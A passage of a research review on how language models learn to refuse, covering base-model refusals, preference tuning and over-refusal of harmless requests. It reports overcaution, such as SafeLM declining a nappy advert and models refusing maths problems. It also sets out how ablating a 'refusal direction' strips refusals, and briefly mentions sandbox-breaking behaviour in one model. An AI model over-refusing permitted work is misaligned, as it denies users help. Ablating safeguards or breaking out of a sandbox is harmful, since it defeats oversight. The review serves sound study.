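Anthropic's cards for 2026 describe similar behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also found that month that Sonnet 5 handled prompts related to Anthropic's usage policy much as earlier models had, but tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request sooner. In July, it placed Opus 5 among the recent models that over-refuse least. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but responded badly to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

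A low false-refusal rate from a developer's own test is hard to interpret without information about the prompts. Llama 2, which became notorious for refusing too much, falsely refused only 0.05% of Meta's ordinary prompts but 27% of its borderline ones. Sonnet 4.5 had the same 0.05% rate on Anthropic's benign prompts, but those were on sensitive subjects, so the equal rates don't mean that the two models are equally cautious. Comparing models from different companies requires giving them the same prompts, as independent audits do.

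Even on one company's test, it is hard to explain why two models refuse at different rates. Opus 4.5 refused benign requests more than four times as often as Sonnet 4.5. New models usually differ in size, pre-training, supervised examples and rewards all at once, so the card's figures alone cannot show which of these caused the increase.

Anthropic sells one model in two forms, which makes the effects of filters easier to separate from those of training. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If Fable's filters block a request that Mythos would answer, preference tuning of the chat model cannot be the reason.

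In early testing, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer of these blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but the percentages do not show how many of the avoided blocks involved harmless requests.

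A blocked request can still get an answer. When Fable's filters stop a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, and shows the user that model's answer. A tester who counts Fable's refusals on these subjects may therefore be measuring the effects of another model's training.

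## What models refuse before preference tuning

Rewards, written policies and filters all act on a model that may already decline some requests. The formula for the odds of refusing multiplies the starting model's refusal rate, so behavior learned in pre-training can affect the results of later training.

### Refusals in three base models

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models and a chat version of each on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

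The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). Alibaba and Google had made chat versions of their own models. For LLaMA 1, the researchers used Vicuna, a chat model that people outside Meta built on it.

A base model only continues text, so the researchers had to present each request as the start of a conversation. Qwen's base model worked with the same template as its chat version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the researchers changed the second speaker's label in its template from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they used plain labels for a user and an assistant. They left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, because it might have shown the base model how to behave.

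The refusal counts come from phrase matching on responses generated with randomness turned off. Phrase matching probably misses more refusals in base models than in chat models, because base models vary their wording more.

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, so Qwen and Gemma must also have averaged about half. Many of Qwen's and Gemma's refusals read like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's gave long moral explanations. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because small edits to the prompt can change a base model's answers substantially.

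### Where the refusals might come from

The simplest explanation is that models learn to refuse by predicting web text. Web pages contain many sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that", often because the writer doesn't know the answer.

Another possibility is contamination, meaning that the pre-training text included answers from ChatGPT and similar systems. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model can learn to refuse without chatbot transcripts. Contamination could still explain why the newer models' refusals sound like a chatbot's. But LLaMA 1 is also weaker than the newer models and sometimes just repeats the instruction, so the age of its training text isn't the only difference between them.

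The prompt also affects how often a base model refuses. A follow-up check used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text from before ChatGPT. With plain speaker labels, it refused 13% of harmful requests. With Vicuna's system prompt in front, it refused all of them, although in many of these answers it wrote that it was unable to help or did not understand. The weights were the same in both tests, so the prompt caused the difference. A base model predicts what the next speaker would plausibly write, and a polite assistant is more likely to decline to help with a crime than an accomplice in a crime novel is.

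Finally, some "base" models may already have been trained as assistants. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen2, its pre-training data included instruction data, as in earlier Qwen models, and text written by Qwen models. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pre-training text. Such filtering could make refusals more likely if it removes harmful answers but keeps text in which people decline, though Kissane and colleagues did not test this.

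Developers of open models document the use of instruction data in pre-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a model report from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the sources for mid-training, a late part of pre-training that uses a smaller and better selection of text. Of about 100 billion tokens, 1.1 billion came from the supervised examples for Tülu 3 and another 5 billion from Flan, an older collection of instruction tasks. The developers included both to prepare the model for later training. The previous version, OLMo 2, also had Flan in its mid-training mix, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). A model called "base" may therefore have seen many examples of an assistant following instructions, even when its developer is open about the training data.

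### Tests on other base models

Later studies found lower refusal rates in other base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, and identified refusals by their opening phrases, as Kissane and colleagues had. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B, whose training text is public, on 60 AdvBench prompts and identified refusals with a trained classifier.

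| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | about half | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, plain labels | 13% | follow-up to Kissane and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 1B | little refusal | Labunets |

These rates are only roughly comparable, because the tests did not all use the same requests, prompt formats or ways of counting.

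OLMo 2 is the clearest exception to the 2024 finding. Its base version seldom refused, but after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it refused nearly every prompt. Small size probably doesn't fully explain the base version's low rate, since Qwen 1.5 has half as many parameters and produced refusals much like a chatbot's. Pythia and OLMo 2, whose training text is public, have the lowest refusal rates in the table. This fits the suspicion that instruction data or filtering raises the rate in some other base models, but two models are weak evidence, and LLaMA 1 refused often without training on chatbot transcripts.

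### Whether tuning strengthens an old habit or builds a new one

If a base model and its chat version both refuse, the chat version may be using the same internal mechanism more often. Researchers test this with a "refusal direction". They record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and subtract their average on harmless requests from their average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector r to the activations makes the model refuse more. To suppress refusal, they remove the part of each activation h that lies along r:

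h′ = h − (h · r̂)r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one.

Kissane and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction taken from the chat models made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it stopped most refusals in Qwen and Gemma, and they concluded that tuning had reinforced an existing mechanism in these two families. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction barely changed the refusal rate, so tuning may have added something new.

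Du and colleagues tried the reverse, using base models' refusal directions in tuned models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version, refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. For Gemma 2 9B, the corresponding figures were 98%, 0% and 87%. They conclude that later training changes the refusal direction, and that a base model's direction is of limited use afterwards. Their results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B are less clear, because removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as far as the 4% reached by removing the chat model's own direction.

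*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found only a weak connection between the refusal mechanisms of the base and tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B. The study compared the two models' refusal directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.155, about twice what a comparison with matched random directions would explain but far below 1. It stayed flat across 13 intermediate copies from the last stage of the base model's training, by which time the model had already seen the Tülu 3 examples.

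Olmo 3's representation of moral content, by contrast, had nearly reached its final pre-training form early on, and supervised fine-tuning rotated it once without rebuilding it. Removing the tuned model's refusal direction ended its refusals but hardly affected its moral judgements. This suggests that the model learned to recognise moral content from ordinary text, while later training built most of the mechanism that makes it refuse. The detailed evidence comes from one model, and similarity between vectors doesn't measure how often the base model refuses.

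These findings are compatible. A base model may respond to a chat model's refusal direction because it has learned how refusals continue, even if it rarely starts one for the same reasons as the chat model.

### When the model lacks the knowledge

Poor answers from a base model can look like caution. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, before tuning, a model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. But a judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. The researchers attribute the model's apparent safety to its poor Hausa. Under the definitions used here, such responses are closer to capability abstention than to refusal, and incoherent ones are neither.

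Developers can also deliberately keep a model ignorant by removing dangerous material from its pre-training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training and kept the models from acquiring much of this knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it.

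That result suggests a way to tell missing knowledge from refusal. If a tester puts the relevant facts in the prompt, a model that lacked them can now answer, while a model trained to refuse will probably still decline. Someone with the model's weights can remove a refusal direction with a small edit, but reversing the effects of data filtering is harder. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites findings that undoing filtering through fine-tuning takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. It also cites work by Rathi and Radford, which found that filtering removed more ability from larger models, in tests up to 1.8 billion parameters.

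Moonshot applied a similar idea to a much stronger model. According to The Next Web in October 2026, the company removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The drop is a measure of lost ability, not of how often the model declines to help with hacking.

Tuning a base model usually leaves its knowledge stored in the same places. Du and colleagues traced where Llama 3.1 8B stores simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They copied activations from a true statement into the processing of a false one and checked whether the model's true-or-false answer changed. The resulting maps for the base and tuned models correlated at about 0.98 or higher. The facts were harmless, so this doesn't rule out changes to dangerous knowledge, but it suggests that a tuned model can decline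 to give information it still stores.

### Gaps and slant in the training text

Pre-training text can also cover an event thinly or mainly from one side. A base model trained on it may then give a vague or slanted account without avoiding the subject. An auditor who sees only the vague answer could mistake it for topic abstention. Including a good article on the event in the prompt would help distinguish the two here too, because a model that isn't avoiding the subject should be able to summarise the article.

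Slanted training text can affect a model's behaviour as well as its factual accounts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pre-training 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about AI systems that act against people's intentions made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Web pages about chatbots that refuse requests could likewise teach a model that AI assistants refuse, though this is a conjecture.

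### Adding refusals to pre-training

Some researchers deliberately include safety text in pre-training data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a constructive refusal. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite such dialogues as educational articles about the ethical reasons for refusing. A base model trained on this material learns refusals from a chat model, as in the contamination explanation, except that here the researchers intended it.

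*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) instead adds regular reflections on safety to the pre-training text. Before any supervised fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on the ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% on two versions trained with reflections. This rate counts harmful outputs, so part of the improvement could come from answers that changed the subject.

The method can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, a model from the *Safety Pretraining* project, declined to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. It also refused to design an advertisement for nappies, with a reply that ruled out help with anything about children's products. Researchers promoting a different method chose these two examples, which don't show how common such refusals are or which stage of SafeLM's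 training caused them.

### What later training adds

Later training makes refusal more dependable and more selective. In Kissane and colleagues' averages, the odds of refusing a harmful request were about ten times as high for chat models as for base models, while both refused 3% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues found a much larger change in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Tülu 3 developers had fine-tuned only on supervised examples. It refused 99% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the base model, and both refused 1% of harmless ones. This model therefore didn't need preference tuning to reach a high refusal rate.

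Preference tuning can reinforce a base model's existing tendency to refuse. Suppose raters choose a refusal 60% of the time and β is 0.1. At the optimum, a starting refusal rate of 21% would rise to about 94%, but a rate of 0.1% would rise only to about 5%. The starting model has normally already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which can completely change how often it refuses. Anthropic's 2022 assistant was not fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers, so tendencies from pre-training probably mattered more there.

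Later training also determines much of the wording. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) compared the safe answers that three tuned model families gave to 2,000 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 typically began with "I can't", Qwen with "I'm sorry" and Mistral with "It's important to note" or a similar phrase.

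## Refusal rates before and after preference tuning

Researchers have tested several open models just before and just after preference tuning, mostly in 2026. This is the most direct way to measure how the tuning affects refusal. Refusal rates fell in some models and rose in others, and the preferences in the training data explain only part of the difference.

### A small model trained on general preferences

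Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made the most careful of these measurements in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026). They took a copy of OLMo 2 1B saved early in pre-training, after about 49 billion tokens, and continued pre-training it in six branches, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: general web text, filtered web text, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful scenarios and included unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions.

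Every branch then went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 100,000 examples, including some refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4 and reward general helpfulness; they do not target safety. The researchers ran both stages three times with different random seeds.

After SFT, the web-text branch refused an average of 89.5% of harmful requests across three test sets (AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe prompts from XSTest), and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. DPO lowered these rates by 32.2 and 24.0 points, to 57.3% and 64.2%. The rate fell more in a version that skipped the extra pre-training, from 87.6% to 49.8%.

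The web-text branch lost 11.7 points on AdvBench, 33.0 on BeaverTails and 51.9 on the XSTest prompts. The XSTest prompts closely resemble harmless questions, which may make them harder to recognise as harmful once a model's tendency to refuse weakens.

Lu and colleagues counted refusals by phrase matching, then checked the method on a new set of answers with WildGuard, a trained classifier. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of the answers, so refusals reworded in ways that phrase matching misses can't explain most of the fall in the refusal rate.

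DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests. On OR-Bench's hard subset, which consists mostly of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the refusal rate fell 13.5 points more in the web-text branch than in the safety-text branch. The safety-text branch therefore refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. A harm classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two branches' answers. The safety text had preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about when to refuse.

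### Why equal models lost different amounts

The two branches refused about equally often before DPO, so a developer who tested them at that point would have missed the difference. Lu and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that DPO had changed the safety-text branch less. In the one pair of runs they examined, the model's parameters changed by almost the same amount on average in both branches.

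Stock refusals in the pre-training text don't seem to explain it either. The text about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, but the branch trained on it did not consistently keep its refusals. The branch trained on synthetic educational text was partially protected, strongly on XSTest but weakly on AdvBench.

The order of the training text also affected how much DPO reduced refusal. The researchers trained two more branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered the average refusal rate across the three test sets by about 21 points when the safety text came last, and by about 36 when it came first.

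This protection weakens with longer pre-training. Safety text kept the refusal rate 9.1 points higher when the researchers added it after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points higher after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points higher after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point difference varied so much between seeds that the true effect may be zero.

The total loss from DPO is probably also smaller in a fully pre-trained model. After 4 trillion tokens and the same later training, the web-text branch still refused an average of 85% of harmful requests, so it could have lost at most 15 points, even if it refused every request before DPO. The 32-point loss is therefore a poor guide to how the same comparisons would affect a model that a developer would release.

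Results from the released OLMo 2 1B, which also had the full pre-training, fit this. Labunets found that it refused nearly all of 60 AdvBench prompts after SFT, and still did after DPO and the later reinforcement learning stages. The Allen Institute used its own training data at each stage, and the refusal rate after SFT was already too high to rise much, but it did not fall much either. Although the rate was stable, the mechanism behind the refusals changed, since removing the refusal direction suppressed refusals much less in the SFT model than in the later ones.

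### Losing refusals by learning arithmetic

Lu and colleagues also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. They trained the two main branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, using an automatic check to reward correct answers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. The refusal rate on the harmful requests fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. Training on a second arithmetic task lowered the rates by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

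This training included no preferences about refusals and no harmful tasks, so refusal rates can evidently fall as a side effect of training a model to do something else. A refusal never passes an arithmetic check, so the model may have learned not to refuse and applied this to other requests, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

A fall in refusal after preference tuning therefore doesn't prove that the preferences were against refusing. In the UltraFeedback runs, the tuned branches favoured the answer GPT-4 preferred in only 49% to 50% of comparisons not used in training, no better than chance. DPO had removed about a third of the web-text branch's refusals while teaching it very little about GPT-4's preferences.

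These are very weak models. After DPO, both branches scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, which is what guessing would give. But the result does not depend on one model family. When the researchers repeated the UltraFeedback experiment on Pythia 1B, the refusal rate fell from 84.3% to 59.0% for the web-text branch and from 79.6% to 69.1% for the safety-text branch.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

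GPT-4's preferences may differ from people's, so Lu and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Refusal fell by 9.1 points in the web-text branch and 6.8 in the safety-text branch. These drops are smaller than might be expected, since Arena voters dislike refusals more than any other feature of an answer.

The Arena run was much shorter, with about 20,000 comparisons and 160 training steps, while the UltraFeedback run had 60,000 and 469. The web-text branch lost roughly 0.06 points per step on Arena votes and 0.07 on UltraFeedback. The amount of training could therefore account for most of the gap, though losses may not accumulate evenly across steps.

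Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that Arena votes had a much larger effect. They ran DPO on Tülu 2 13B, which had completed SFT, separately for each of 14 preference datasets. The model's safety score was 91.8 before DPO. Training on Arena votes released in 2023 lowered it to 67.3, and training on those released in 2024 lowered it to 58.1. With the other 12 datasets, the score stayed between 89.5 and 93.1.

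This score averages results from ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, with an F1 score for refusals on XSTest, so it is not a refusal rate. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that were correct. A model could lose points by writing more toxic text, refusing fewer unsafe prompts or refusing more safe ones. The researchers suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers, which fits the evidence from the votes.

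The two studies rank the datasets in opposite orders. UltraFeedback reduced refusals in Lu and colleagues' small model far more than Arena did, but left the safety score of Ivison and colleagues' larger model at about 92. Training settings may explain Arena's stronger effect on the larger model. Ivison and colleagues trained on the data three times instead of once and set β to 0.01 instead of 0.1, which weakens the penalty for changing the model. They used the same settings for UltraFeedback, though, so these can't explain why it didn't lower the larger model's safety score. The larger model's longer pre-training or the different measure of safety might explain that.

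The algorithm or its settings also affected the result. When Ivison and colleagues fitted a reward model to the 2023 votes and trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, the safety score fell to 79.4, compared with 67.3 under DPO. Their PPO runs used a β of 0.05, five times the DPO value, so the stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model may have limited the drop.

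### Anthropic's comparisons on other models

The HH-RLHF comparisons helped make one of Anthropic's own models evasive. But when Ivison and colleagues trained a model on the same data with DPO, its safety score rose only slightly, from 91.8 to 93.1.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used HH-RLHF to train Llama 7B and three Pythia models with between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each model before this training, after SFT on the preferred answers, and after either PPO or DPO. In one test, a user gives the model private information, stresses that it must stay private and then asks for it. The model should decline, so this is similar to a test of refusing harmful requests, which the paper does not include.

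The models gave the information away more often after training. Averaged over the models and both algorithms, leakage rose by 12%, mainly during PPO or DPO rather than SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness comparisons made the models more likely to comply.

Yet the models also became better at recognising wrongdoing. They initially failed to identify 56.8% of the actions that people had labelled morally wrong. This fell to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Evidently, learning to judge actions as wrong did not teach the models to withhold private information.

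Training on the same dataset was thus followed by evasiveness in one assistant, almost no change in a safety score, and a greater willingness to reveal secrets. The measures differed, and so did the training, including its mix of hostile and ordinary prompts.

### Comparisons designed to teach refusal

If general preferences affect refusal only indirectly, training on comparisons between refusals and harmful answers should affect it more clearly. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* seems to show this for Hausa. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an existing chat model, and translated data from PKU-SafeRLHF into Hausa. They ran SFT and then DPO, once with 3,000 human-corrected examples and once with those plus 7,000 uncorrected machine translations.

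After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 40.5% of 200 harmless prompts with the smaller dataset and 24.5% with the larger one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) cut both rates to 11%, or 22 prompts. The reported refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts was 100% before and after DPO. With only 200 harmless prompts, the true refusal rate after DPO could be anywhere from about 7% to 16%, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

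The researchers conclude that DPO taught the model when to refuse, but their other results suggest that it mostly undid the SFT. Before any Hausa training, the model had a false refusal rate of 9.6%, close to the 11% after DPO. The share of its replies to harmful prompts that were rated low quality also returned to about where it began, at 94% to 95%. With the larger dataset, the model was slightly less helpful after DPO than before, although it refused far fewer harmless prompts.

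The 100% figure is also misleading. An AI judge marked replies as safe or unsafe, and the researchers counted the safe ones as refusals. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model trained with DPO rambled about the shop and its history without helping or refusing. Similarly, the false refusal label included non-answers, such as replies in Chinese.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) reports a larger test, using five existing chat models and 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts that people wrote in Arabic. SFT on refusals alone made three of the models refuse at least 96% of harmless prompts within ten steps, or about 320 examples. Mixing in helpful answers prevented this. The researchers then picked one SFT version of each model that refused roughly 90% or more of harmful prompts.

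The DPO stage used 10,000 pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer, and another 10,000 pairs on harmless prompts. Each harmless pair contained two helpful answers in one version of the data, and a helpful answer ranked above a refusal in the other. Training on the second version should have increased refusal of harmful prompts and reduced refusal of harmless ones.

None of the four models tested this way changed as intended on both measures. ALLaM and two Qwen models refused fewer prompts of both kinds, although ALLaM's refusal rate on harmless prompts barely changed. Llama 3 8B refused more of both kinds, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 22.0% to 31.3%. The fifth model, Fanar, was trained with only the first version of DPO, and it also refused more of both kinds than its chosen SFT version did.

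Adding refusals to the harmless pairs barely changed refusal rates. The median change was a fall of 0.4 points on harmless prompts and a rise of 0.3 points on harmful ones. By contrast, Mu and colleagues had stopped a model at OpenAI from refusing every harmless prompt by adding low-rated refusals to its data. Their reward model scored the refusals that the chat model wrote, whereas DPO only has to make the particular refusal in each pair less likely, so the model may still refuse in other words.

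The Arabic changes are modest, and some are uncertain. The AI judge that counted refusals matched human labels 88.7% of the time, and each DPO result comes from a single run. Runs on the same data can also differ widely. With the first version of the pairs, one Llama run refused 74.8% of harmless prompts and another refused 29.5%.

The table collects the refusal rates before and after DPO. Harmful rates for Lu and colleagues are averages over their three test sets.

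| Study | Model | Preference data | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, web text | UltraFeedback | 89.5% → 57.3% | – |
| Lu and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, safety text | UltraFeedback | 88.2% → 64.2% | – |
| Lu and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, web text | Arena votes | 89.5% → 80.4% | – |
| Lu and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, safety text | Arena votes | 88.2% → 81.4% | – |
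| Labunets | OLMo 2 1B, as released | Allen Institute's own data | nearly all → nearly all | – |
| Zbib and colleagues | ALLaM 7B | Refusal beats harm, help beats refusal | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Zbib and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | Same | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| Zbib and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Same | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Zbib and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Same | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |
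| *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* | Qwen 2.5 7B, 3,000 examples | Safe reply beats harmful reply | 100% → 100%, including incoherent replies | 40.5% → 11% |
| *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* | Qwen 2.5 7B, 10,000 examples | Same, plus pairs of two safe replies | 100% → 100%, including incoherent replies | 24.5% → 11% |

Adding the 7,000 extra Hausa pairs, each with two safe replies, made no difference to refusal after DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that, on another safety dataset, removing the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe made the model trained with DPO much safer. The model also became much less helpful, because the pairs of two safe answers had shown which safe answers were better.

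### Teaching models to admit that they cannot answer

Preference tuning can also increase capability abstention. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three image-accepting models on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image. It compared each original model with versions trained on 10,000 examples to decline such questions, using four training methods.

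Besides SFT and DPO, they tried two related methods. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training, so the model also imitates the chosen answers. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) compares answers by their average probability per token and needs no frozen reference model. The table shows how often each version refused when the prompt gave no instruction about refusing.

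| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

All the methods raised abstention in all three models, but by very different amounts. SFT and ORPO, the two that train models to imitate example answers, raised it above 80% in every model. DPO multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 4 in the smallest model, 1.2 in the middle one and 15 in the Qwen model. Under the idealised formula, the same preferences and the same β would give the same multiplier in each model.

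For the smallest model, instructing the original model to refuse when the image held too little evidence was as effective as DPO. The instruction raised its refusal rate from 13.9% to 40.9%.

Even where abstention rates were high, some replies mixed a refusal with an attempt to answer. These made up up to a third of the smallest model's replies after ORPO, and up to 24% of the Qwen model's replies after DPO. Suresh and colleagues also asked the trained versions to describe 176 images, and none refused. That is an easy test, however, and harder questions with clear answers might have revealed some over-refusal.

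### How far the direction follows the data

Refusal changed in line with the preferences in the training data most clearly in the image experiment. The fall in safety after training on Arena votes also fits what the voters preferred. The Arabic experiment is the clearest counterexample. Three models refused fewer harmful requests after training on thousands of pairs in which the refusal was the preferred response, while Llama refused more harmless requests even though the refusal was the rejected response in every harmless pair. Training on arithmetic lowered refusal without any preference data.

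How often the models refused before DPO may explain some of this. In the image experiment, the original models rarely declined, so training had a lot of room to increase abstention. In the text experiments, SFT had just raised refusal to around 90% or more, and DPO often reversed part of that change. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 69.9% of harmful Arabic prompts before SFT, 92.4% after it and 89.5% after DPO. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8.3% to 18.6%, then fell to 13.7%. The Hausa model returned almost to where it had started, and Lu and colleagues' models lost much of what SFT had taught them.

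This suggests that many kinds of further training will remove some of the refusals a model learned in a short round of SFT. The pattern appears across a few experiments, but none of the researchers set out to test it, and Llama and Fanar don't fit it. It would also mean that refusal rates can fall even when the comparisons favour refusing, if the comparisons are too few or too unlike the model's own answers to offset the loss.

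A better test would be to train one model twice on the same pairs, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the second run. Any difference in refusal between the two runs would come from the preferences, while a change common to both would come from the extra training. None of these studies includes that comparison for a chatbot. Movva and colleagues swapped 1,000 Arena votes and found a large effect, but they measured it only in the reward model.

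## Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too, even when every training example has the right label. In Zbib and colleagues' Arabic experiments, for instance, supervised fine-tuning made one Qwen model refuse more harmful prompts, but it also more than doubled the model's refusals of harmless ones.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tried to explain or reduce this effect. Most used SFT to teach refusal, so their results apply to preference tuning only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because preference tuning can also make refusals more likely on some prompts and changes parameters that the model uses for all prompts. But preference tuning also makes rejected answers less likely, which could change how far refusals spread.

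### Harmless words in harmful requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are usually harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also mentions making a video and endorsing a product, and it opens with "Can you help me". If the model is trained to refuse this request, it can learn to associate any of these with refusing. The researchers call such cues "refusal triggers".

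To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests in a training set, removing the harm and keeping the rest. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open it and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The researchers kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then paraphrased each rewrite at three levels, each less like the original. The third-level paraphrase of the example left out the filing cabinet, and the user asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

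The model was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which at first refused fewer than 4% of the rewrites. The researchers fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, giving the harmless examples four times the weight. It then refused 71% of the rewrites, 64% of the second-level paraphrases and 45% of the third-level ones. The third-level version of the filing cabinet request drops the word "legally", so it is no more clearly lawful than the first rewrite. The model therefore seems to have reacted to how closely requests resembled its training data rather than to how risky they were.

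If harmless cues cause the problem, training on helpful answers to requests containing those cues should reduce it. Xue and colleagues trained one version of a model with 248 of the rewrites as the harmless part of its data, and another with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The Alpaca version refused 99.9% of OR-Bench's hard subset and 96% of a set of school maths problems, while the version trained with the rewrites refused 59% and 1%. This comparison overstates the benefit, because a model that refuses arithmetic is an unusually bad starting point. But close resemblance to the harmful requests mattered. On a set of general user requests, the model refused 21% after training with the rewrites and 60% after training with the third-level paraphrases.

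The researchers also taught refusal by reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. This is closer to RLHF than SFT is, but it is still only an analogy because the scores did not come from human comparisons. With Alpaca as the harmless data, refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset rose from 17% to 98%, while the model still refused none of the maths problems. In this experiment, refusals spread mainly to requests that resemble harmful ones.

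Triggers could make a model avoid a subject when the rule forbids only certain requests about it. Suppose a developer forbids insults against a religious minority, and the group's name appears in the safety data only in requests for insults. Because the name always appears with a refusal, the model may also decline a question about the group's festivals. Xue and colleagues did not test this directly. Their rewrites keep both the subject and much of the phrasing of the original request, so the results can't show whether the model had learned to refuse the subject or the phrasing.

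### How training on one prompt affects another

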